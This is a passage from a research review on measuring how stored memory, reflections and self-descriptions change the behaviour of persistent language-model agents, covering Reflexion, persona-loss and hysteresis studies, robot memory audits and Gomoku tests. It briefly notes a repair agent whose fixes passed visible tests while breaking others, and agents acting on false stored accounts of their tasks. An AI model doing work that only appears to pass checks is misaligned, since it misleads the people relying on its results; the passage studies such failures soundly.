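If a model misunderstands why it failed, the lesson it writes can be worse than no lesson. Dixit and colleagues looked for this in the public logs of Reflexion running GPT-3.5 Turbo on AlfWorld. They measured how often a reflection nearly copied an earlier one about the same task, and called the memory for a task frozen when at least half of the reflections after the first were near-copies. The memory was frozen for 16 of the 50 tasks on which the agent had written reflections.

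None of the 121 reflections on those 16 tasks named the object the agent was supposed to handle. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The prompt restated the correct task every time. Dixit and colleagues call this memory confabulation, meaning that the agent stores a false account of its task and keeps acting on it. Their measure can also count sound reflections that don't name the object, such as "open the drawer before searching it".

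Tasks with frozen memory took more attempts, but they may have been harder. To test whether memory was the cause, Dixit and colleagues reran all 16 tasks and wiped the memory before each attempt. The agent solved two of them on the first attempt, after needing seven and eight attempts with its reflections. It did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts. The test therefore showed harm from memory in at most 2 of the 16 tasks, and those two results could be due to luck, because they list only one result for each task.

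The remaining 14 cases are puzzling because Dixit and colleagues count none of the 16 tasks as solved with the original memory, yet list between 2 and 14 attempts to solve each one. If the listed figures are correct, the original agent solved ten of these 14 tasks within ten attempts, using supposedly useless reflections, while the agent without memory solved none. That would suggest that the reflections helped, or that something else differed between the old runs and the new ones. Running both agents again at the same time, several times per task, would show whether the reflections helped.

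A false lesson can also return after someone deletes it. Suppose the weather agent wrongly concludes that an old station list causes most failures. It then checks the list at the start of every task, and its logs record each check. If someone deletes the lesson, a later reflection on those logs may produce it again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026). They found associations between earlier rules and newly written ones that are consistent with this explanation, but they don't claim to have proved it.

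Wang and colleagues also compared agents that stored records of past tasks with agents that stored rules and summaries drawn from them. Across three models and three environments, agents with records did better on new tasks in seven of nine combinations. The largest gap was on WebShop with Qwen3-Coder-Next, at 50.7% against 38.3%. This extends the comparison between transcripts and lessons across tasks, and gives some reason to keep the original records even when an agent also writes lessons. It doesn't show that reproduced errors caused the gap, because summaries may also leave out useful detail. A direct test would plant a false lesson in some agents, delete it after several episodes and count how often their later reflections recreate it, compared with agents that never had it.

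Models also repeat mistakes when they review their own work on an open-ended task. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new questions like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question needed an obvious but wrong answer and a single correct one, and could not copy a published item. Three language models judged the results. On average, 23% of the questions were valid at first, and 44% were valid after the models reflected on the invalid ones and tried again.

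That rise is weak evidence for reflection, because the researchers kept the valid questions from the first round and added any new ones, so the score could not fall. When a second attempt failed, it had the same kind of fault as before in 85.4% of cases, compared with the 74.7% expected if faults occurred at random in their usual proportions. Most of the repetition therefore came from a few faults being very common, though it was more frequent than chance would produce.

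Weatherhead and colleagues also included an arm they call "retry", which did about as well as two of the three styles of written reflection, keywords and step-by-step instructions. The third style, in which the model explained its failure, did better. The retry arm asked the model to replace the failed questions, so it was closer to a notice-only control than to a plain retry. The comparison suggests that keywords or step-by-step instructions added little beyond telling the model it had failed and letting it try again.

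### When reflection adds something

Reflection is most likely to help when the feedback gives the model new information. DeVilling (2025), in *Why LLMs can’t self-correct without grounding*, asked three small, older models to improve their own answers ten times in a row. Without new information, the amount of text they changed per round fell by 55% from the early rounds to the late ones, and their accuracy did not rise. Adding one outside check, such as running the code, increased the amount of change again. This is only minor support for reflection, because changing more text doesn't necessarily improve it and the experiment had no plain-retry arm.

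In materials discovery, each simulated experiment returns a measure of a material's stability, which is more informative than a pass or fail. Tan, Tsang and Qian, in *Does Verbal Self-Reflection Transfer to Long-Horizon Scientific Discovery?*, ran agents on 30 chemical systems for eight episodes each. With reflection, the agents found 4.6 more new stable materials per episode using Qwen3-30B and 6.5 more using Qwen3.5-122B. Their results also improved from one episode to the next. Independent retries would not produce this trend, so something carried over between episodes was probably helping. An arm that gave agents a plain list of the materials already tested, instead of reflections, would show whether the improvement depended on reflection.

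The agents in that experiment also searched more narrowly, concentrating on families of materials close to those already known to be stable. A narrow search is efficient only if the reflection steers it in the right direction. When bad advice leads to wasted attempts, selecting among the attempts can help by discarding their results.

*When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (Li and Tao, 2026) tested reflection under two ways of making several attempts. In best-of-five, the agent made five complete attempts in sequence. In tree search, it considered several possible next steps, and a second model scored them and steered the search towards the better ones. Neither agent learned during the search whether its answer was correct. Reflection produced no significant gain on any of four benchmarks under best-of-five, but it produced significant gains on two of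 three benchmarks under tree search.

Li and Tao suggest that the scoring model removes steps based on bad reflections before they ruin the attempt. This is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from one benchmark. On WikiSQL, a set of database questions, reflection added similar amounts under best-of-five (9.8 points) and tree search (11.8 points). The gains differed greatly only on questions about a knowledge graph, where they were 1.4 and 11.6 points. Even there, five attempts without memory solved 31.9% of the questions, while tree search with reflection solved 34.8%. Much of the gain under tree search made up for the search's poor performance without memory. The samples were also small, with 49 to 69 questions on these benchmarks.

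Bai and colleagues' method, VEX², applies selection to plans. After each failure, the model lists several strategies, divides the remaining attempts among them and recommends one for the next attempt. VEX² beat plain retry in all six settings, by 1.6 to 17 points, and four of the intervals excluded zero. Bai and colleagues were testing their own method, and it used more tokens than plain retry in every setting, so it needs a comparison with equal computation. Still, the result suggests that a record of failure is more useful when the agent keeps alternatives open than when it commits to one explanation.

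Finally, the model has to be able to act on the lesson. When Dixit and colleagues repeated the 16 AlfWorld tasks with GPT-4o-mini, every reflection named the correct object, but the agent solved only two tasks, the same two that GPT-3.5 Turbo had solved without memory. Similarly, in 92.8% of the repair agent's failures, its lessons named a file that the official fix changed. But retries passed only slightly more often when the first file listed was correct (37.6%) than when it wasn't (34.8%), so the agent's failures rarely came from not knowing where to look.

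An experimenter can test for this limit by adding an arm in which the agent receives a correct lesson from someone who knows the cause of the failure. For the rainfall test, the lesson could read "Two days in April have no reading, and the average must leave them out." If the agent still fails as often as it does with a plain retry, better reflections are unlikely to help. If it succeeds with this lesson but not with its own, the weak step is writing the reflection.

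## Testing the self-state by removing, restoring and swapping it

After many episodes, a persistent agent and a stateless baseline differ in their situations as well as their prompts. To isolate the stored text's current effect, an experimenter can save one agent partway through its history, make several copies of it and change only the text each copy receives.

| Change | With the weather agent | What a difference in behaviour can show | What it leaves open |
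|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Run the same probe on copies with and without SELF.md | Something in the file affects the agent | Which part matters, and whether other text would do as well |
| Restoration | Drop the file for one turn of a session and put it back for the next | The behaviour depends on the file, not on how long the session has run | Whether it depends on what the file contains |
| Swap | Keep the folder, conversation and task, and insert a different file | The behaviour follows the content | Whether the new behaviour suits the history in the file |

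The timing of a removal affects what it tests. If the weather agent runs without SELF.md from episode 1, its folder will also be different by episode 22. Removing the file from a copy saved at episode 22 does not change the folder, so it tests only what the file contributes from then on.

Restoring the file is informative mainly within a continuing session. If the experimenter rebuilds the entire prompt word for word, the old probabilities must return, by the replay argument, so the test only checks the software. In a continuing session, the replies the agent gave without its file are still in the prompt and might keep it from behaving as it did before the file was removed.

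### Removing one part after another

Generative Agents, the simulated town from 2023, provides an early example of removal. Park and colleagues ran the 25 characters through two simulated days with the complete software. They then interviewed the characters about themselves, their memories and their plans, and repeated the questions with less and less of the stored record available. A hundred people ranked the answers by believability, and Park and colleagues converted the rankings into scores using a rating system designed for competitive games.

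| What the answers could draw on | Rating |
|---|---|
| Observations, plans and reflections | 29.89 |
| Observations and plans | 26.88 |
| Observations only | 25.64 |
| A human writer's impression of the character | 22.95 |
| None of the stored record | 21.21 |

Removing reflections while the characters still had their plans lowered the score by 3.0 points. Removing the plans as well lowered it by another 1.2. No version kept the reflections and removed only the plans, so the order of removal may have influenced which part looks more important. If reflections and plans are useful mainly in combination, removing either one first also removes the benefit of having both. If they largely repeat each other, the first removal has little effect and the second has a larger one. A version with reflections but no plans would have helped to separate these cases.

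Each removal also shortened the prompt, and Park and colleagues didn't replace the missing text with neutral text. All the versions answered from a record produced by the complete software, because separate simulations would have drifted into different states. The 3.0 points therefore measure what stored reflections added to an interview, but not how two days without reflection would have changed what the characters did.

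### The agent that stopped answering as Paul

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* applies removal and restoration to a single identity description. The study began with an accident in February 2026. After OpenClaw had sent a series of scheduled messages called heartbeats, Paul's user greeted the agent on Discord. The agent referred to Paul as somebody else and denied that it could reach the user on Discord. When the user pointed out that they were talking on Discord, the agent went back to replying as Paul.

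The researcher first suspected that repeated automatic exchanges had displaced the persona, and tested this by rebuilding the prompts with the persona text in place. Some runs also replayed the original conversation word for word. None of the 46 test messages produced a failure.

The source code suggested that the real cause was the software supplying the persona text only on the first turn of a session. In a log of outgoing requests from a test session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, while the conversation remained intact. The remaining instructions belonged to the underlying program, whose assistant is called Claude.

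The researcher then reproduced this fault deliberately. One arm received the persona text on every turn, and the other received it only on the first turn. Each session received the user's greeting after 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats. The researcher counted a session as a failure if the agent sent the user the code word for answering heartbeats, failed to recognise the Discord channel, or treated Paul as someone else. In follow-up sessions, the researcher changed what came before the greeting or restored the persona text.

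| Before the test message | Persona text with the test message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 15 heartbeats | Present, as on every turn | 0 of 20 sessions failed |
| 1 to 15 heartbeats | Absent | 37 of 40 sessions failed |
| A conversation with the user, rich in details about Paul | Absent | 0 of 20 sessions treated Paul as someone else |
| Heartbeats without the persona text | Restored | 10 of 10 sessions had no failure |
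| A turn on which the agent treated Paul as someone else | Restored | 5 of 5 sessions spoke as Paul again |

The number of heartbeats changed how the agents failed, but not how often. All ten sessions with a single heartbeat and no persona text failed, as did all ten with fifteen. Five of the ten agents sent back only the code word after one heartbeat, but none did after fifteen, when they more often explained that the message was for Paul.

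The agent sometimes kept its persona after losing the persona text. When it had just talked with its user as Paul, it continued as Paul in all 20 sessions, though with so few sessions the true failure rate could be as high as about 16%. A heartbeat is automatic, unlike that conversation, and contains almost nothing about Paul. The researcher acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. Testing an automatic message full of details about Paul, or a human message with as little about him as a heartbeat, would help to separate them.

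#### Normal conversation without the persona

After each failure, the researcher sent the correction that the user had sent in the original incident. This restored ordinary conversation in only 13 of 37 sessions. In further tests, agents that had apparently recovered were asked, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had received the persona text throughout.

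Those counts come from a scoring rule that the researcher adopted after the coders disagreed. Agents with the persona text typically said they were Paul and ran on Opus 4.5, while some of the recovered agents said they were Claude and that Paul was the bot's name. Both kinds of answer mention two identities, so the new rule counts only the one the agent claims as its own. The original rule, set in advance, gave 0 of 18 against 15 of 17, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the change. But when three models applied the original rule to the agents with the persona text, their counts of agents identifying as Paul ranged from 6 to all 17.

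The problem was hidden when the greeting left out Paul's name. None of ten agents without the persona text treated Paul as someone else, yet all ten identified themselves as Claude when the researcher asked. Someone who checked only whether the conversation sounded normal would have recorded ten successes. The delivery software could also hide failures, because it stripped the code word from the start and end of each message and dropped any message that was then empty. Of the 37 failed replies in the main experiment, 9 would have been dropped and 19 would have reached the user without the code word.

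#### Prompt placement and accumulated state

The Paul study is good evidence that identity text has a dependable effect when the software includes it in the system prompt on every turn. A conversation in which the agent has already spoken as Paul is a less reliable substitute for that text. The study is weaker evidence about the effect of placement, because the researcher only included the text in the system prompt or removed it, leaving traces in earlier replies. Putting the same text at the start of every user message would test whether the system prompt has a special effect.

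Besides the persona, the missing block contained the heartbeat instructions and information about the channel. Their absence could explain why agents sent the code word to a user or didn't recognise Discord. Restoring the block without its explicit mention of Discord still prevented failure in all ten sessions, so that line wasn't necessary. But the restored block seems to have included the heartbeat instructions, so their effect can't be separated from the persona's. This objection applies less to the answers to the identity question.

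The study doesn't show how much a self-state built up over many episodes affects behaviour. Paul's persona text didn't change during the experiments, the sessions were short, and the researcher scored names and channels rather than work. An agent that calls itself Claude might still do its job exactly as Paul would. To test this, an experimenter could remove SELF.md from the weather agent partway through a session and count how often it still asks before changing shared code. The agent might forget its role but keep asking, because the conversation contains an earlier case in which asking helped. The experimenter would also need to test more than one model, since the Paul study used only Claude Opus 4.5.

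### Restoring the description but keeping the memories

Paul's behaviour returned when its persona text was restored. In the main experiment of *Layered Mutability*, an agent's behaviour only partly returned when it got its original description back but kept the memories it had gathered under another one.

The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini. Its original description told it to be careful, ask questions and be open about uncertainty, while the edited one told it to be decisive and minimise caveats. The agent built up memories by having a series of exchanges under the edited description and deciding whether to store each one. The test consisted of five workplace decisions with missing information, such as how to handle a suspicious payment. GPT-4.1 scored every answer from 1 to 7.

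| Arm | Readiness to act | Thoroughness | Attention to uncertainty | Decisive style | Match with current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memories | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description and memories | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

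The hysteresis ratio is the share of the behavioural change that remained after the restoration. For decisive style, the change under the edited description and memories was from 2.0 to 7.0, and the score after the restoration was 5.4:

H = (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

A ratio of 0 would mean that the agent had returned to its original behaviour, and a ratio of 1 that restoring the description had made no difference. The same calculation gives 0.65 for readiness to act and 0.94 for both thoroughness and attention to uncertainty, so the result depends considerably on the choice of score. The scale also stops at 7, which the agent had already reached in decisive style before it had any memories, so the judge couldn't record a further rise when the memories were added. Five tasks and one model are too few to justify reporting the ratios to two decimal places.

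#### The cause was still in the prompt

The paper concludes that an agent's visible identity can return before its behaviour does. This matches the scores, but the restoration didn't remove everything that favoured quick answers. The agent's memories came from exchanges in which users asked for the same behaviour the edited description called for. One wanted a quick next step with few caveats, and another told the agent to compress any uncertainty. These requests were still in the restored agent's prompt, so a careful agent that had never seen the edited description might have answered just as decisively because its users preferred it.

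This also makes the low score for matching the current description hard to interpret. The description called for careful answers, but the memories recorded users' wishes for brief ones, so the agent couldn't fully satisfy both. Following the users' wishes isn't obviously a failure to recover.

Two more arms would show whether the edited description had a lasting effect on the agent. In one, the agent has the original description throughout, goes through the same exchanges and decides what to store. If it also scores about 5.4 for decisive style, the edited description had no detectable lasting effect. If it scores closer to 2.0, the edited description probably changed what the agent stored, and the experimenter can compare the two sets of memories to see how. Each arm would need several agent histories.

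The other arm gives a fresh agent the original description, plus the same preferences written as impersonal notes, such as "This team wants the next step first and few caveats." The notes should match the memories in length and in how often they repeat the request. A score of about 5.4 in this arm would mean that plainly stating the users' preferences was enough to produce the remaining change. If the agent's own memories had a larger effect than the notes, the experimenter would have reason to examine the memories' first-person form or the particular events they describe.

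#### A second experiment with neutral memories

In a second experiment, the author replaced the users' preferences with 50 short questions and answers about software. GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each worked through ten tasks three times. The author measured how far each answer was in meaning from the answer given with the original description and no memories. The average hysteresis ratios were 0.78 and 0.80.

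These ratios can't be evidence of hysteresis. The 50 items were the same under either description, so the restored prompt contained only the original description and those items. An agent that had never received the edited description would have had the same prompt. The experiment therefore measured how 50 unrelated questions and answers affect a reply. They may have made replies shorter, since GPT-4o mini's replies averaged 1,580 characters without them and 575 with them. The experiment also compared each control answer with itself, which gives a distance of zero, so the result contains no estimate of sampling noise.

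The author acknowledges that this experiment can't separate the effect of memories from that of any other change to the prompt. The author has planned a larger study of 2,700 answers that adds an arm with inert text of matching length and one that restores the description and clears the memories. The prompt in the cleared arm is identical to the control's, so any difference between the two should be noise.

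### Controls that cannot show the effect

A stateless control is useful only if the measurement allows it to behave like the persistent agent. Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, compared a stateless agent with three agents that carried a numerical mood from turn to turn. A program rated how positive or negative the latest exchange was. The software used this rating to update the mood, then wrote the mood into the next prompt. If r(t) is the rating, v(t) the mood and w(t) the speed at which the mood is moving, the rule is

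w(t+1) = μ w(t) + (1 − μ) ( r(t) − v(t) )

v(t+1) = v(t) + w(t+1)

The constant μ controls momentum, and the three agents used values of 0, 0.8 and 0.95. Each agent went through the same 25-turn conversation five times. The other speaker became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. Subaharan measured hysteresis as the area between the falling and recovering parts of the mood curve. It was zero for the stateless agent and 4.36, 6.85 and 21.19 for the other three, in order of increasing momentum.

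The measured outcome was the mood variable itself. A rule with momentum lags behind its input even without a language model, so the rise in hysteresis follows largely from the equations. The stateless agent's score was zero by construction. Subaharan also counted the stateless agent as failing to recover in all five runs, but its mood had stayed near zero, so there was little to recover from.

The agent with μ at 0 offers a better clue about behaviour. Its rule reduces to v(t+1) = r(t), so it carries forward only the last rating. Its mood still fell and recovered, while the stateless agent's ratings stayed flat with the same conversation partner. Writing the mood into the prompt may therefore have changed the agent's replies. To test this directly, people could rate the replies without knowing which arm produced them. Another arm could insert the mood from the same turn of a different run.

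*Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* isolates the update step well by using control agents whose reflections are recorded but never change the probabilities that govern behaviour. In a simulation without a language model, the average distance between agents' probability tables reached 1.91 with updates and stayed at exactly 0 in the control, where nothing could alter the tables. When a language model later generated the agents' answers, those for the control agents overlapped more in wording than those for the updated agents (0.39 compared with 0.27). But the control agents had nearly identical profiles, so the model was largely restating its prompts.

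#### Agents without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, with ten cycles per run. Szeider told each agent in the prompt that it had no task and could do what it wanted. The agent kept a memory store across cycles and ended every cycle with a private note to itself, which became part of the next input. It could also message a human operator.

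Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent carried out projects, such as designing an algorithm based on ant trails. In four, it ran experiments on itself, and in the other seven it wrote philosophical accounts of its own nature. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 were projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 were philosophical, so differences between the models probably explain much of the variation. Low sampling temperatures, which make a model's choices less random, may also have made repeated runs more alike.

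Every agent had both the memory store and the notes, so the experiment can't show what either contributed. The prompt described an agent that "exists in cycles" and explores, which may have encouraged some agents to write about their nature. The operator could also influence them. One Gemini agent asked about its purpose, learned that the system was meant to observe what emerges when an agent is free, and then chose emergence as its first topic.

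Three further arms could keep the prompt and remove the memory store, the notes or both. Grok 4 would suit a swap because its three runs showed three different patterns. After five cycles, the experimenter could swap the memory stores and latest notes between the agent doing a project and the agent writing philosophy. If each takes up the other's work, the stored text was directing the agents' behaviour. If they keep to their old patterns, the experimenter should check whether the software left some earlier text in the prompt.

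### Giving two pasts the same present

The robot study mentioned earlier, *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, uses a method called a Counterfactual Memory Audit to measure separately whether memory changes a robot's actions and whether it guides them. In one task, Put Back, a robot lifts a block from a tray and later has to return it to the same tray. When the robot must choose between the two possible trays, both are empty and the camera shows the same scene whichever one the block came from, so the robot can identify the right tray only from memory.

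The audit tests whether changing the memory changes the robot's movement, whether the robot chooses the tray that fits its history, and whether the movement takes the block closer to that tray. It also tests whether the robot chooses correctly for both histories with every random seed tried. The main results came from Mem-0, a control system that turns camera images and memory into movements.

| Result | Put Back | Later decision in the Swap task |
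|---|---|---|
| Pairs of histories in which the movement changed | 64 of 64 | 24 of 24 |
| Choices that fitted the history | 72.9% | 50% |
| Pairs correct for both histories in every repeat | 20 of 64 | 0 of 24 |

In the Swap task, the robot exchanges two blocks using an empty third tray. Changing its memory altered the arm's path in every pair of histories, but the robot headed for the same tray under both, so it was right exactly half the time. It would have scored perfectly on a test that measured only whether memory changed the movement.

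The Put Back average hides a different problem, which is poor performance at one target position. The robot chose correctly 86.5% to 97.9% of the time for three target positions but only 11.5% of the time for the fourth. Requiring success in every repeat makes such failures visible, but the standard becomes stricter as experimenters add repeats. A robot with an independent 95% chance of making each choice correctly would get all six right in only about 74% of pairs. Experimenters should report both the average and the number of fully correct pairs.

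#### Replacing a memory during a run

The researchers also replaced memories during ordinary Put Back runs and let the robots continue. They tested Mem-0 and a second system, BridgeVLA++, in 48 continuations each. With a memory rebuilt from its own history, BridgeVLA++ succeeded every time and Mem-0 failed once. With a borrowed history that pointed to the opposite target, both went to that target and failed every time. The control runs, which used each robot's own history, show that the replacement procedure did little harm by itself.

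Robots with a misleading memory consistently went to the wrong place, while robots with no memory sometimes chose correctly. In a separate set of Mem-0 runs, robots with cleared memories succeeded in 5 of 24 cases at an early point and 6 of 24 at a later one. An agent's score without its memory file therefore doesn't indicate how it will behave with another agent's file.

Restoration showed which part of the memory the robot couldn't rebuild. The researchers assigned 36 runs of the Swap task to have Mem-0's memory cleared partway through. Six succeeded without restoration, and 20 succeeded after the robot got back one protected item of 4,096 bytes. There were also 20 successes when the full memory was rebuilt, and 26 in undisturbed runs. By the time of the restoration, the robot had refilled the rest of its memory from new observations, so the protected item was the only difference. A text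 agent may similarly refill its self-state file by reading its logs, in which case a removal test lasting several episodes could miss much of the file's effect.

Outside a simulation, sampling noise can be larger than the effect of swapping the memory. On a physical two-armed robot, changing the random seed moved the joints about nine times as much as swapping the memory did. In 32 Put Back attempts, the robot selected the correct target 6 times and made no selection 19 times.

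#### The same test with the weather agent

These robots store arrays instead of text, but the design also works for a text agent. The weather agent's user asks for all times in UTC in one history and for each station's local time in the other. The agent records the request in its usual way. The experimenter then gives both versions of the agent the same folder, which contains no clue about time zones, and asks for a time column in the rainfall export. The experimenter scores each result against both histories. If the versions choose different variable names but both use UTC, the self-state has changed the code but hasn't led each version to the time zone its user requested.

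The robot researchers also varied the detour the arm had taken earlier, which shouldn't affect its choice. The arm chose correctly 75.3% of the time after one route and 75.7% after the other. For the weather agent, the experimenter could keep the time-zone answer the same and vary which test the agent repaired beforehand. If that changes the time zone in the export, the agent isn't relying only on the relevant part of its past.

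#### Whose history it is

Giving an agent another agent's past can improve its score nearly as much as giving it its own. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, had language models answer survey questions as 100 British respondents. One arm received only a demographic profile. A second also received five events from the respondent's life, and a third received five events from other respondents' lives in the same format. The table shows the KL divergence between the models' answers and the people's, which is zero when the two distributions match.

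| Model | Profile only | Other people's events | Own events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.15 | 5.57 | 5.29 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 6.83 | 4.73 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.32 | 3.78 | 3.55 |

Other people's events produced 84% to 87% as much improvement as a respondent's own events. Without this control, nearly all of the improvement would have seemed to come from each agent's own past.

The small remaining difference is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues chose a respondent's own events for relevance to the question but chose other people's events at random. The measure is also a poor test of whose past an agent has, because it compares the overall spread of answers, which can stay realistic even if every agent answers like the wrong person. A better test would select both sets of events by relevance and compare each agent's answers with those of the person it represents.

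## Choosing tasks and scoring behaviour

A badly chosen task can hide an effect, as a poor measure can, because a self-state can't improve work that doesn't depend on its contents.

### Tasks in which earlier episodes matter

A task tests persistence only if an earlier episode supplies something that the later one requires but doesn't repeat. The weather agent's time-zone test meets this condition, because neither the later request nor the folder contains the user's earlier answer. If either did, the stateless baseline could succeed too. Unrelated test questions don't test persistence, because an agent can answer each one without having seen the others.

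*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 701 tasks whose sessions depend on one another. In the shopping tasks, an agent might buy a television in one session and have to choose a stand that fits it in a later one. In the travel tasks, people join a group trip one at a time, and a newcomer may want a hotel rated higher than another traveller's. The 221 web search tasks came from 830 difficult questions. The researchers discarded those that an agent with search tools could answer in a single interaction and split the rest into steps that each add a condition. People checked that each step was answerable from the conditions so far.

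This screening removes easy questions, but an agent can also fail a question because the right page is hard to find. A more direct check is to give the stateless baseline only the last step and discard the task if the baseline succeeds. Every agent in the main comparison by He and colleagues has memory, so the comparison can't measure how much memory contributed.

The results show that remembering a conversation isn't enough. Agents that come close to a perfect score on LoCoMo, the benchmark of long conversations that Jeong used, did poorly on these tasks. Averaged over the five kinds of task, a small GPT-5 model completed 16% with the full transcript, 12% to 14% with systems that extract or reorganise memories, and 17% to 20% with systems that search an index of past sessions. These gaps are small, and a single physics problem changes the average by one percentage point.

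With one search method, the agent got the last step right in 28% of the web search tasks but only 9% of all steps right. So even in the tasks it completed, it answered at most about a third of the steps correctly on average. It evidently needed to remember the conditions from earlier steps, but not to have answered those steps correctly. Such tasks test whether an agent remembers what a user wanted. In a test of a reflection loop, the earlier episodes should include the agent's own mistakes or discoveries, such as the three tests that the weather agent broke.

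A task can also be too hard to show any difference. No agent completed a travel task in the main comparison. When *Harness the Memory* (2026) tested several memory systems on the same tasks with a smaller model, all of them scored between 2.6% and 4.0%, even with credit for partly correct plans. The experimenter can check for this problem with a short pilot that runs the baseline with and without the necessary fact in the prompt. If the fact doesn't raise the score, an agent that remembers it is unlikely to do better either.

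### Probes the self-state has never described

The weather agent might learn to ask before changing the date parser but not before changing other shared code. Repeating the date parser task would test only whether it remembers that case. To test for a broader lesson, the experimenter needs probes that require the same judgement in situations the agent has never recorded.

Writing these probes first is safest. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026), the researchers set aside the test tasks before building the sequence of learning tasks. They froze the agent's stored material during testing, switched off reflection and kept the test results out of later updates. An agent that chooses its own activities may still come across a probe's situation by accident. The experimenter should decide beforehand to drop such a probe from every arm, since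 dropping it from only one would make the arms' scores hard to compare.

Probes should also vary in how closely they resemble the agent's experience. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that trade in simulated markets, using a read-only copy of each agent's stored material before the first of five learning episodes and after each one. Some test markets resembled those the agent had learned from, while others changed how the agent saw the market or whom it traded against. Three of the five methods for writing reusable skills beat the baseline in the familiar markets but fell below it in the altered ones.

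Lin and colleagues also varied the order of the learning episodes. Five episodes of one kind test learning. Two episodes of one kind followed by three of other kinds test whether the agent keeps what it learned. In a third sequence, the rule changes after three episodes. For example, the weather agent's user might switch from UTC to local time. No method's gain in adapting to the changed rule remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

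The baseline is as necessary here as in a single test. The agent that stored nothing scored lower at the fifth update than at the second in 23.6% of sequences. It had nothing to forget, so those drops were noise. The agent that stored reflections scored lower in only 15.7% of sequences, which might have looked like a forgetting rate without the baseline.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect of stored material in two ways, by comparing the agent with the baseline and by switching off the material during a test. The agent with reflections scored 0.169 above the baseline in familiar markets and 0.162 above it in altered ones, but switching off its reflections lowered its score by only 0.015. By the replay argument, an agent without its stored text should behave like the baseline, so the drop should have been similar to the agent's lead. The mismatch suggests that noise, or some other difference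 between the prompts, was about as large as the apparent benefit of reflection.

### What each measure can establish

| Measure | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Choices scored by a rule | The agent more often picks actions that the rule counts as good | Whether those choices lead to a good result |
| Task success | The agent as a whole does better work | Which part of it helped, and whether the check missed any damage |
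| Consistency across sessions | The agent repeats its choices | Whether the choices are good, and whether they come from its state |
| Ratings by people | The behaviour looks different to people, for example more tactful | Whether the rated quality leads to better results |
| Ratings by model judges | The same, for far more replies, if the judges agree with people | Whether people would agree on kinds of reply that nobody has checked |
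| Self-reports | What the agent writes about itself when asked | Whether it behaves that way |

Measuring task success requires a good check. Some of the repair agent's fixes passed the visible tests but broke other tests. Task success can also be too coarse a measure to show a change in one habit, such as asking questions.

Consistency is easy to misread because a model with a strong default is consistent without any memory. If the baseline never asks about shared code, its sessions all agree. A better measure compares agreement within one agent's history with agreement between histories:

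individual consistency = P( same choice | two sessions of one agent ) − P( same choice | sessions of two different agents )

Suppose every baseline session has an independent 50% chance of asking. Any two sessions then agree half the time, so the measure is zero. Now suppose half of the persistent agents always ask and the other half never do. Two sessions of the same agent always agree, and sessions of two different agents agree about half the time, so the measure is about 0.5. The average rate of asking is 50% in both cases, so comparing averages would miss the difference. A high score doesn't show that an agent's habit is good.

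### A rule for good moves in Gomoku

The Gomoku experiment by Ban and colleagues combines several of these measures and shows how their results can conflict. Any board position can be set up again exactly, so an agent can face it with and without its stored material. Three agents, all using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, learned by playing the same programmed opponents. Reflexion wrote lessons as text, which the model read before choosing each move. Voyager wrote small programs, called skills, and a script for choosing among them. DGM (Darwin Gödel Machine) repeatedly rewrote the code of its playing strategy. Ban and colleagues then froze all three agents and tested them.

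A separate program listed the acceptable moves in each position, so no language model had to judge them. If a player could complete five in a row, the program accepted only moves that did so, even when the opponent was also about to win. Otherwise, it looked for moves such as blocking the opponent's winning point or making an open four (four in a row with both ends free). The tests used 1,756 positions from DGM's games and 120 made by rotating and reflecting 22 handmade ones.

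Ban and colleagues judged five properties in order and stopped at the first that failed:

1. The agent has stored something, and its later decisions use it.
2. The stored material changes its moves by more than sampling noise does.
3. A larger share of its legal moves are acceptable.
4. In complete games, no other part of the system prevents it from taking an available win.
5. Later versions keep the earlier gains and add new ones.

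An agent with the first four properties has, in their terms, formed a capability. The fifth concerns whether it goes on improving.

#### Reflexion

Reflexion had six memories of seven lessons each, one for every combination of three opponents and two kinds of feedback. The feedback was either the result of each game or the result with a full list of moves. All six memories passed the second test, since they changed more moves than sampling noise did, as the earlier comparison of runs showed. The overall share of acceptable moves also rose. That share is the product of two others:

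P( acceptable ) = P( legal ) × P( acceptable | legal )

| Memory | Legal moves | Acceptable moves | Acceptable share of legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, first run | 49.8% | 8.0% | 16.0% |
| None, second run | 51.0% | 8.2% | 16.1% |
| Range over the six memories | 63.8% to 83.5% | 9.2% to 10.3% | 11.6% to 14.5% |

The whole gain came from fewer illegal moves. The share of legal moves that were acceptable didn't rise on either set of positions, so Reflexion failed the third test.

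The evidence from the smaller set is weak. Its two runs without memory scored 37.1% and 32.9% on this measure, and three of the six memories scored above the lower figure. On the larger set, all six memories scored below both runs without memory.

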